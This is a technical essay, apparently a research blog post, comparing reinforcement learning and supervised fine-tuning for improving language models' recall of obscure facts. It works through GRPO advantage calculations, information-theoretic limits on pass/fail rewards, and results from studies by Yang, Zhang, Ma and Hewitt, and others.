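This is good evidence for the central claim of the imitation argument, at least in small models giving short answers. But it counts against Goldberg's stronger conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers. He assumes that nobody knows what the model knows. The people writing examples usually don't, but a developer can estimate it by sampling the model's answers and comparing them with reference answers, as Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues did. Supervised fine-tuning can then teach the model when to decline to answer.

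Labeling questions this way takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort theirs. The labels also become outdated if later training changes what the model can recall. Reinforcement learning avoids separate labels because it scores the current model's own answers, but it can encourage either guessing or declining, depending on how it scores "I don't know".

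### The InstructGPT objection

A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed to a chart in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. It shows that the model with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base model and the models that also had reinforcement learning. If imitation teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects it, the model with only supervised fine-tuning should have hallucinated more than the others.

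Another commenter replied that the chart combines models of different sizes. According to this reply, the paper's appendix shows that the supervised model hallucinated less only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and that its lead was smaller than the lead that the model trained with reinforcement learning had on other measures, such as following explicit constraints. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the largest model is most like later chatbots, and following instructions better doesn't cancel out a higher rate of invented facts.

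A better answer is that the chart measures InstructGPT's hallucinations on tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the text in the prompt. A model that invents a detail in a summary already has every fact it needs in the prompt. Goldberg limits his argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own stored knowledge, and he says that supervised training works very well for tasks based on a supplied text. The InstructGPT result is therefore compatible with his argument but doesn't support it.

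InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was also a poor test of whether rewards can discourage guessing, because it relied on people's preferences. According to The Decoder, Schulman described these preferences as favouring what sounds right. A fairer comparison would train two copies of the same base model, one to imitate correct answers and the other with rewards based on those answers, and then ask both about obscure facts that neither had trained on.

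## What does reinforcement learning do to weakly held knowledge?

Yang, Zang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). They trained copies of three small models on the same questions, teaching some copies to imitate correct answers and training others with reinforcement learning, then tested them on other facts. On Natural Questions, average accuracy rose from 25% to 39% with reinforcement learning but only to 26% with imitation. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, reinforcement learning did barely better than imitation.

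### Scoring answers in groups

Yang and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues described in DeepSeekMath (2024). The policy is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the language model. For each training question, the current model writes a group of rollouts, and a grader gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes each rollout's advantage:

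advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts about the composer's birthplace. If each has a 10% chance of naming the right town, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If exactly one does, the average reward is 1/8. Before scaling, the right rollout has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives about +2.65 and −0.38.

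The program changes the weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. About three of the seven wrong rollouts will name the wrong town the model gives most often, so the update lowers that town's probability the most.

The full formula in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) includes two safeguards that keep the changes small. The first compares each rollout's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio passes a limit. Yang and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. The second subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

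If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 43% of the time for the composer and 92% of the time for a town that the model names in 1% of its answers. Davis and Recht (2025) argue in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no improvement to the algorithm can avoid this limit. If neither the model nor the developer can produce right answers, training can't make progress.

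### Why rare right answers gain slowly

A rare right answer also gains probability slowly when the model does sample it. Suppose each possible town has its own score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the right town has probability p, raising its score by a small amount raises p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, which is very little when p is small.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning, plain policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. For a single question, the average reward is p. The right town's score therefore rises by η × p(1 − p), where η is the learning rate, and this raises p by η × p²(1 − p)². The scores of the wrong towns also fall, each by η × p times that town's probability. Adding their effect gives

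increase in p ≈ η × p² × [(1 − p)² + sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong towns]

For the composer, the part in square brackets is about 1 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten towns, so p grows at a rate of about η × p².

Supervised fine-tuning on the right town minimizes −log p. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so one factor of p cancels and p rises at a rate of about η × p. The rate differs from that of plain policy gradient because supervised fine-tuning supplies the right town every time, while plain policy gradient depends on the model naming it, which happens in a share p of rollouts.

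Davis and Recht showed that when rewards are 0 or 1 and there are very many rollouts, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, which puts it between the other two methods. The table shows how fast p grows under each method, in units of the learning rate.

| Method | Quantity it raises | Growth at p = 10% | Growth at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| GRPO with very many rollouts | 2 arcsin √p | 0.03 | 0.001 |
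| Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer | log p | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Raising p from 1% to 10% takes about 40 times as many steps with plain policy gradient as with supervised fine-tuning, and about six times as many with GRPO. GRPO is slower than that with only eight rollouts per question, because the scaled advantage of a right answer can't exceed 2.65. With that limit, Davis and Recht's formula gives a growth rate at p = 1% of about a quarter of the figure in the table.

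*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for some problems, a softmax policy trained on a closely related objective stays stuck for a number of steps proportional to the number of possible answers. This fits the p² rule, under which the time to escape grows with 1/p. A model that starts with no preference among 10,000 towns gives the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000, so 1/p equals the number of towns.

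Developers can change the weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it then gets an advantage of +7, and each wrong one gets −1. With more rollouts, the method comes closer to raising log p, as supervised fine-tuning does. The paper reports that its models needed up to 20 times fewer samples on mathematical problems than models trained with GRPO, but this doesn't show that the method helps with obscure facts. A model trained this way also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer log p, or any other such rescaling, to p itself.

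These growth rates are for one question whose answers have separate scores. In a real network, the same weights affect the answers to every question, so learning one answer can also change the answers to other questions.

### Four ways of training on the same questions

A developer can't write a training question for every obscure composer, so the important test is whether a model gets better at recalling facts the training questions didn't cover. If only the training questions mattered, supervised fine-tuning would be the obvious choice, because it is faster and needs the same reference answers as the grader.

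Yang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models had to give a single short answer without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA, with 2,000 to 10,000 training questions from each. A larger Qwen model graded the answers in both training and the final test.

To remove overlapping facts, the researchers looked for training questions that resembled each test question and had the larger Qwen model decide whether any of them asked for the same fact. This removed about 9% of the Natural Questions test set and a smaller share of the other test sets. The filter kept test questions that shared only an answer with a training question. For example, it would treat "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Who created Hermione Granger?" as asking for different facts, though training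 on one would help with the other. All the training methods had this advantage, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

The researchers compared GRPO with three other methods. GRPO used five rollouts per question and eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the reference answer to its most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples taken before training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled five answers to each question from the current model, trained it on a correct one if there was any, and repeated this up to 15 times. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models.

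| Training method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

On Natural Questions, supervised fine-tuning quickly raised accuracy on the training questions but hardly changed it on the test questions. The gain from reinforcement learning was about as large with proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, as with GRPO. Reinforcement learning also helped a large model, raising the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on Natural Questions from 35% to 50%. Models trained on one question set also improved on the others, except when either set was SimpleQA.

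Yang and colleagues think reinforcement learning did best because it uses answers from the current model and penalizes the wrong ones. Rejection sampling also uses the current model's answers but ignores the wrong ones, while their version of preference optimization penalizes wrong answers, but only those collected before training.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that fresh answers mattered much more than penalties. They trained Qwen3 8B on 731 PopQA questions that it got wrong and whose subject and answer never appeared close together in a large public text collection. They then tested it on 208 questions about different kinds of relationship. It had got each of these wrong three times, although the subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times in the collection.

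After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered 1.0% of the 208 questions correctly. It answered 2.4% after rejection sampling from the original model, 9.6% after rejection sampling that kept drawing new answers from the current model, and 10.1% after GRPO. When GRPO reused answers from the original model, it answered only 3.4% correctly.

The difference between 9.6% and 10.1% is a single question, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from penalties. But mathematically, the benefit should be small. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that subtracting an average reward, which gives wrong answers a negative advantage, normally reduces noise without changing the expected update. Less noise may still have helped Yang and colleagues, whose rejection-sampling run on Llama improved for a while and then collapsed. They also drew new answers only once per pass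 through the data, while Zhang and colleagues did so for every batch.

These studies may also understate how well supervised fine-tuning can do. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a case in which supervised fine-tuning cut a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 63.1 to 43.8, although the first token of the right answer stayed near the top of the model's ranking. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore be that it does less damage. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), how well supervised fine-tuning carried over to new questions depended heavily on the training data, both on its amount and especially on whether it covered rarely used solution methods. A larger or more varied set of examples might have narrowed the gap.

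### Which wrong answers became right

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, to see which wrong answers reinforcement learning would correct. They looked at the questions the untrained model got wrong with greedy decoding. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers among the 128 samples. The composer's birthplace, at 10%, or about 13 right answers in 128, would be in this group. Training corrected about 84% of those with at least 65 right answers, and between 6% and 13% of those with none.

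Strangely, a model can answer a question correctly in more than half of its samples and still get it wrong with greedy decoding. The right answers may have been worded in several ways. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can produce a wrong answer when the probability of the right one is split among wordings that start differently. Or the grader may have rejected a correct greedy answer because of its wording. Either way, the fact was already well stored in the model, and training mostly made the model express it more reliably.

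The more impressive corrections are on questions the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Yang and colleagues take these as signs of deeply suppressed knowledge, but some are probably luck. A model that guesses differently after training will gain some right answers and lose others by chance, and these percentages count only the gains.

The pass@k results show the same shift. The trained models answered as many questions correctly with one or two samples as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, the two were much closer. This suggests that training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce. The results are weaker evidence that the models had stored those answers, because lucky guesses also count towards pass@k.

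Reinforcement learning must have changed which answer the models favoured. If it had only made them surer of the answers they already favoured, the untrained models would have matched the trained ones when the researchers took the most frequent of 32 sampled answers. This majority voting barely improved the untrained models' accuracy. For the composer, the change would mean that the right town, which started at 10%, became more likely than the wrong town, which started at 40%.

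### Training on questions the model never got right

Yang and colleagues then tested which training questions caused the improvement. They sorted the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were right, and trained separate models on equal-sized groups. Training on questions with at least 65 right answers produced 31% of the gain from the full training set, averaged over the models and question sets. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and questions with none produced 83%, even though they made up about 18% of the training data. A mix of the last two groups produced the whole gain.

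A model that scores 0 out of 128 on a question may still sometimes answer it correctly. If it gives the right answer 2% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 128 samples is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%. So the true rate could be as high as about 2%, and for many questions it may be a few tenths of a percent. During training, five rollouts in each of eight passes give the model 40 attempts at each question. At a constant rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 55%, and at 0.5% it is 18%. Across 1,800 questions with an average rate of 0.5%, the model would produce about 360 right answers.

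The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily in all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model occasionally producing a right answer, which training then reinforced. In a group of five answers with one right, the right answer has a scaled advantage of +2. If four of the five are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.5, and if all five are right, the model learns nothing. This helps explain why the easy questions were of little use.

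But by the p² rule, an answer that starts at 0.5% should gain very slowly on its own. Training on each question probably helps with the others, because each success changes weights the model also uses to answer them, which makes further successes more likely. The same changes carry over to the test questions. That would also explain why hard training questions were the most useful while easier test questions improved the most, since training on hard questions would improve the model in general, and this would help most with facts it was already close to recalling.

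### Training the reasoning that comes before the answer

Reasoning helps models recall facts even when a question has only one step, so developers might do better to train the reasoning than to forbid it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly published model. They first found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved the model's recall but not its mathematics, and concluded that its earlier training hadn't taught it to reason well about facts.

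They then trained it on TriviaQA with groups of eight rollouts. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and 0.5 if it only contained the reference, with a small deduction for wrong formatting. The reasoning earned no points. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on reasoning that the original model had written before giving correct answers.

They scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the same words as the reference. For extracted recall, another model picks out the one answer the response commits to, and that answer counts as correct if it contains the reference.

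| Question set | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted recall, before | Extracted recall, fine-tuned on correct reasoning | Extracted recall, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

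The exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, but extracted recall rose by only 10, so most of the exact-match gain came from learning to put the answer in the expected form. The 10-point rise is better evidence of improved recall. There were smaller gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which the model hadn't trained on. On SimpleQA, the rise in extracted recall was too small to be statistically significant.

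Ma and Hewitt couldn't find a clear improvement in the reasoning. It grew slightly longer on average, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, but the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model first named Rabindranath Tagore and then answered with an invented Pakistani writer. The trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". But on a question about a dam, the trained model named Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico.

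Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers left recall on TriviaQA at about 26%, compared with 45% for the original model when the researchers prevented it from reasoning. Ma and Hewitt tried three settings and got similar results. Such a large drop suggests that the method damaged the model, so we learn little about reinforcement learning from the fact that it did better.

### Better recall or better wording?

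Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unlocking knowledge that the model already has. Their test questions asked about facts that weren't in the training questions, so training must have changed something more general than how strongly the models held each fact. The models might have learned to rely more on the specific name in a question and less on what is typical, which would help with composers they never trained on. They could also have learned how long, specific or definite an answer should be to score well, which would carry over to new questions too.

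The researchers' check of the grader suggests that wording contributed to the measured gain. They had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People marked 56 answers right before training and 64 after, while the Qwen grader marked 45 and 59. The grader never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 right ones before training and 5 after. Some of the measured gain in this sample therefore came from right answers becoming easier for the grader to recognize. With only 100 answers at each stage, the true share could be much larger or close to zero.

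The results also depended on how strictly the grader judged wording. When the reward required an exact match with the reference, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1 to 4 points, compared with 13 to 16 points when Qwen judged the meaning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards, because an exact match rejects right answers in different words. This is plausible, but the untrained models already answered 21% to 30% of these questions correctly by Qwen's judgment, so exact matching would have to reject most of their right answers to make rewards as rare as on SimpleQA. Much of the larger gain may have come from the models learning which wording Qwen accepts. Human grading of answers to the same questions before and after training could settle this, if it covered a few thousand answers instead of 200.

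Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for unlocking that depends less on wording. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. When both models were prompted to work down from chapter to category to code, the gap shrank to less than 8 points. The prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must have already stored much of what it needed. However, the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and medical codes are organized in a hierarchy, unlike isolated facts such as a composer's birthplace.

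Their experiment with 208 PopQA questions is more controlled. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10%, which is hard to explain by new information because the model never trained on those facts during reinforcement learning. However, the starting score was 0% partly because the researchers kept only questions that the model had failed three times. It might have answered a few correctly on a fourth attempt without further training. The training also rewarded any response that contained an accepted answer, so if the researchers scored the test the same way, the model could have gained by mentioning several candidates. The gain is also modest for facts that probably appeared many times in the pretraining text.

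### Little extra on the rarest facts

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the long-tail questions in PopQA by only 1.9 points for Llama, 1.7 for OLMo and 0.2 for Qwen, compared with 10 to 17 points on Natural Questions. Both methods improved PopQA scores by about 5 to 8 points over the models before this training.

Some of this shared improvement may come from better guessing. PopQA's training and test questions came from the same templates, so a model can learn that occupations are often "politician" and that the answer should be a single word, without recalling anything about the person. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this easily, which may be why it did so much better on PopQA than on Natural Questions, where the questions were typed into a search engine by people and vary more in wording.

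On SimpleQA, Llama and Qwen scored slightly lower after reinforcement learning, and OLMo scored slightly higher. All three changes were smaller than one percentage point, which could be due to chance with about 2,200 questions. The models initially answered only 4% to 5% of the questions correctly, so most groups of five rollouts would have contained no right answer and given the models nothing to learn from.

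This limits how far developers can follow Yang and colleagues' advice to favour questions with no right answers in 128 samples. That advice came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model probably had a small but real chance of answering many such questions correctly. A model can also score 0 out of 128 because it has stored nothing about the question, and more rollouts would then produce only an occasional lucky guess. If the composer's correct birthplace comes up in 10% of answers, a few passes of training will almost certainly include some successes to reinforce, but if he appeared only in a single concert programme that the model has since forgotten, training can reinforce only lucky guesses.

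## Can reinforcement learning add knowledge that is missing?

Reinforcement learning can add a missing fact to a model if the model guesses it. If the model happens to name a composer's home town correctly, the grader rewards the answer, and after enough such successes the model will name the town reliably. But if the model is no more likely to name the right town than many others, it may need thousands or millions of attempts to guess it. The grader also needs the correct answer from the start, so the developer could have shown it to the model instead.

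### Waiting for the first success

A right answer with probability p appears on average once in 1/p rollouts. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a developer needs n rollouts, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the right answer has a probability of 0.1, as in the composer example, 29 rollouts give a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. The same chance takes about 3,000 rollouts at a probability of 0.001, which is what a model would give each of a thousand equally plausible towns, and about three million at 0.000001. With GRPO's groups of eight, the model learns nothing from a group that doesn't contain the right answer. Fewer than 1% of groups would contain it at 0.001, and only one in 125,000 would at 0.000001.

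The same limit applies to reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new approach have no successful rollout to learn from.

### The information in a pass/fail score

Information theory gives another way to see the problem. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. According to *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, a model that gives the right answer a probability of p can learn at most this much from one trial:

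shown the answer: −log₂ p bits

given a pass/fail score: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Probability of the right answer | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success | Bits from one pass/fail score | Bits from seeing the answer once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 0.00002 | 20 |

The figures for pass/fail scores are averages. If an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, a success provides the full 10 bits of information, but each failure provides almost none.

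*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small test in which a model learned an answer in two episodes when it was shown the answer. When it got only a pass/fail reward, the number of episodes it needed grew almost in proportion to the number of possible answers.

Reinforcement learning provides less information per token than pretraining, and the gap grows as answers get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering gets a score worth at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the maximum is a hundred times lower.

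The length of the reasoning matters much less for simple facts. Ma and Hewitt's model wrote only about 100 tokens of reasoning per trivia question, so a score could carry up to 0.01 bits per token. But if the model has a 0.001 chance of answering correctly, the score carries only about 0.0001 bits per token, the same as in Ord's example of long reasoning.

The total information that reinforcement learning provides over a whole training run is also small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. At no more than one bit per rollout, that is at most 5.3 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies contained 47.6 bits each, so the run could teach about 110,000 of them even if every bit went into storing facts. Their capacity estimate implies that a 7-billion-parameter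 model can hold nearly 300 million.

Ord stresses that these are ceilings, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Graders can also give partial credit, which carries more information. And much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can produce great depth in the tasks it covers but little breadth. That would make it poorly suited to adding long-tail knowledge, which consists of a little information about a very large number of subjects.

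*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative reply, argues that reinforcement learning works so quickly because the few bits of information it provides all concern success at the task, while most of those in pretraining concern something else. The reply agrees that this works only when the model is already close to succeeding, and gives this as the reason developers first train on examples of the desired behaviour.

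In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an example of how little information a model may need to improve. They trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and left the rest of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same number of trained parameters reached 83%. Part of the gain may have come from the form of the answers, because the untrained model scores 88% on the same problems elsewhere in the paper. In any case, 26 bytes could hold only about four of the invented biographies, so the model must have relied on mathematics it had already learned.

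None of this helps much with a birthplace that the model never stored. The model lacks the information that identifies the town, and a sentence that states the town supplies all of it at once.

### The dispute over new reasoning skills

In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution that appears nowhere in the training text, because a program can check the solution, for example by running tests on the code. Checking a birthplace, by contrast, requires a record of it. Reinforcement learning therefore has a better chance of producing new skills than new facts, though researchers disagree about whether it produces new skills at all.

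Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. They sampled each model up to hundreds of times per problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts at each. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

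With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by chance through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one validly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain the result, at least on school mathematics.

They also concluded that the untrained model could already write the trained models' solutions. The evidence for this broader claim is more limited. One test measured the probability the untrained model assigned to 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two problems, which is too small a sample to represent a whole subject.

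Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The solutions came from outside the model, like a document that supplies a fact the model lacks.

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training penalized the model for drifting away from a reference copy, so they periodically replaced that copy with the current model to keep progress from stalling. On some tasks, the starting model failed no matter how many answers they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. The gains were largest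 on tasks where the starting model had performed worst.

Both studies may be right about what they measured. Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of problems that their starting models already knew well, while many of the *ProRL* gains were on unfamiliar puzzles. A model that fails every hard version of a puzzle can still improve by succeeding on easy versions and applying what it learns to the hard ones. Some of the initial failures could also have happened because the model didn't know how to format its answer, in which case it learned less than the improvement suggests.

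*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could gain a new ability by improving old ones. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts, even though it has learned no new steps.

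Recalling a composer's birthplace usually involves no reasoning steps that reinforcement learning could improve. Better reasoning might help a model infer the town from other facts it has stored about the composer, but not if it has stored none.

### Gains and losses at large k

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. If one rollout in eight is right on a problem, and the true success rate is close to that, at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and lower the model's chances on other problems.

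In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

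Some of this turnover is probably luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

Their other experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no right answer among the eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating it on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. A group of eight wrong answers would provide no learning signal under GRPO, but wrong answers score −1 in this paper's formulation, so training can presumably still make them less likely and leave more probability for other answers.

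Eliminating wrong answers this way could work for a problem with a few tempting wrong approaches. It would be hopeless for finding a composer's home town among a thousand plausible ones, because penalizing eight of them leaves 992.

Work from 2026 has weakened the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion by showing that a model can gain new solutions even while its overall pass@256 falls. But it hasn't overturned their account of ordinary training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still says that such training mainly changes how likely the model is to give answers it already samples, unless it gets outside help, such as distillation or search. It is still unclear how much more a model can learn to solve through long training runs and carefully ordered problems.

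### Making rare worked solutions dominant

Even when reinforcement learning adds no new knowledge, it can turn something a model learned from rare examples into its usual behaviour. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) give a clear theoretical account of this in *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Their main task is parity, in which the model receives a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product.

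A worked solution for the product of −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 lists the running products −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, the last of which is the answer. Each step takes only one multiplication, so a network can learn it easily. A short solution contains only the final +1. Networks are extremely slow to learn this for long strings, because every number affects the answer and no smaller group of them helps predict it.

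One study trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of 50 numbers. When a quarter of the training examples were worked solutions, the models wrote correct solutions of this kind in about a quarter of their samples. In the rest, they guessed and were right half the time, so their overall accuracy was about 62.5%.

With greedy decoding, accuracy stayed at 50%, even after more than 12 million examples. To see why, let p be the share of worked solutions. A worked solution always begins by repeating the first number of the string, and a short one happens to start with the same number half the time. After writing that number, the model can either continue the working or stop. The probabilities are

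continue: 2p/(1 + p)

stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.25 it has a 40% chance of continuing, so greedy decoding always stops and gives a meaningless answer, even though the model has learned to solve the task.

Reinforcement learning changes the shares. Suppose each round keeps only the right answers and trains on them. All the worked solutions survive, but only half of the short ones do, so the new share of worked solutions is

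p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

One round raises the probability of a worked solution from 25% to 40%. This is above the threshold, so greedy decoding then gives the right answer every time. Each round doubles the odds of a worked solution, so reaching the threshold takes six rounds from 1% and only 19 from one in a million. But starting from one in a million, the early rounds would need millions of samples to include any worked solutions, so the sampling limit still applies.

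Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. The training it needs grows manageably with string length, as long as worked solutions don't become exponentially rarer for longer strings. In the transformer experiments, starting reinforcement learning too early could fail, with models writing longer answers before they had learned to get the steps right.

A more realistic test gave similar results. When Llama 3.2 3B was fine-tuned on GSM8K with worked solutions for only 5% of the problems, its accuracy levelled off below that of a model that had worked solutions for all of them. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. The model then improved further, with solutions that looked different from the examples, probably because it was using what it had learned in pretraining.

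Something similar could happen with facts. If a model is right more often when it relies on a composer's name than when it gives a typical town, rewards could make it rely on the name usually rather than occasionally. That would fit the gains that Yang and colleagues saw on facts outside the training questions.

The comparison does not hold for missing facts. Worked solutions were a small share of the parity data, but there were still about three million of them, all showing the same procedure, whereas a model has only ten mentions of a composer from which to learn one town. If the model has kept nothing from those mentions, it has no rare correct behaviour for rewards to amplify.

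### Writing missing facts into the weights

To store a missing fact, a model has to train on text that states it, preferably in many wordings so that it can also recall the fact later. For obscure subjects, another model can write those variations. Yang, Band and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024).

In one experiment, a language model listed the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and stories, then wrote new passages about how they were related. The originals contained about 1.3 million tokens and the new passages about 455 million, or 350 for every original one. After training on the new passages, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to the documents, up from 39%. Training on the original documents alone didn't help.

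The version of GPT-4 that wrote the passages could have added facts of its own. But GPT-4 answered only 51% of the questions without the documents, so the smaller model probably learned a good deal from the documents themselves.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had the model choose how to study each document, for example by inventing questions about it or linking it to other facts. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 66% of a set of SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, about four times as many as after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. Models of similar size scored around 4% on SimpleQA after reinforcement learning on questions and answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study text was generated from documents that contain the answers, though the method is meant to teach the model what those documents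 say.

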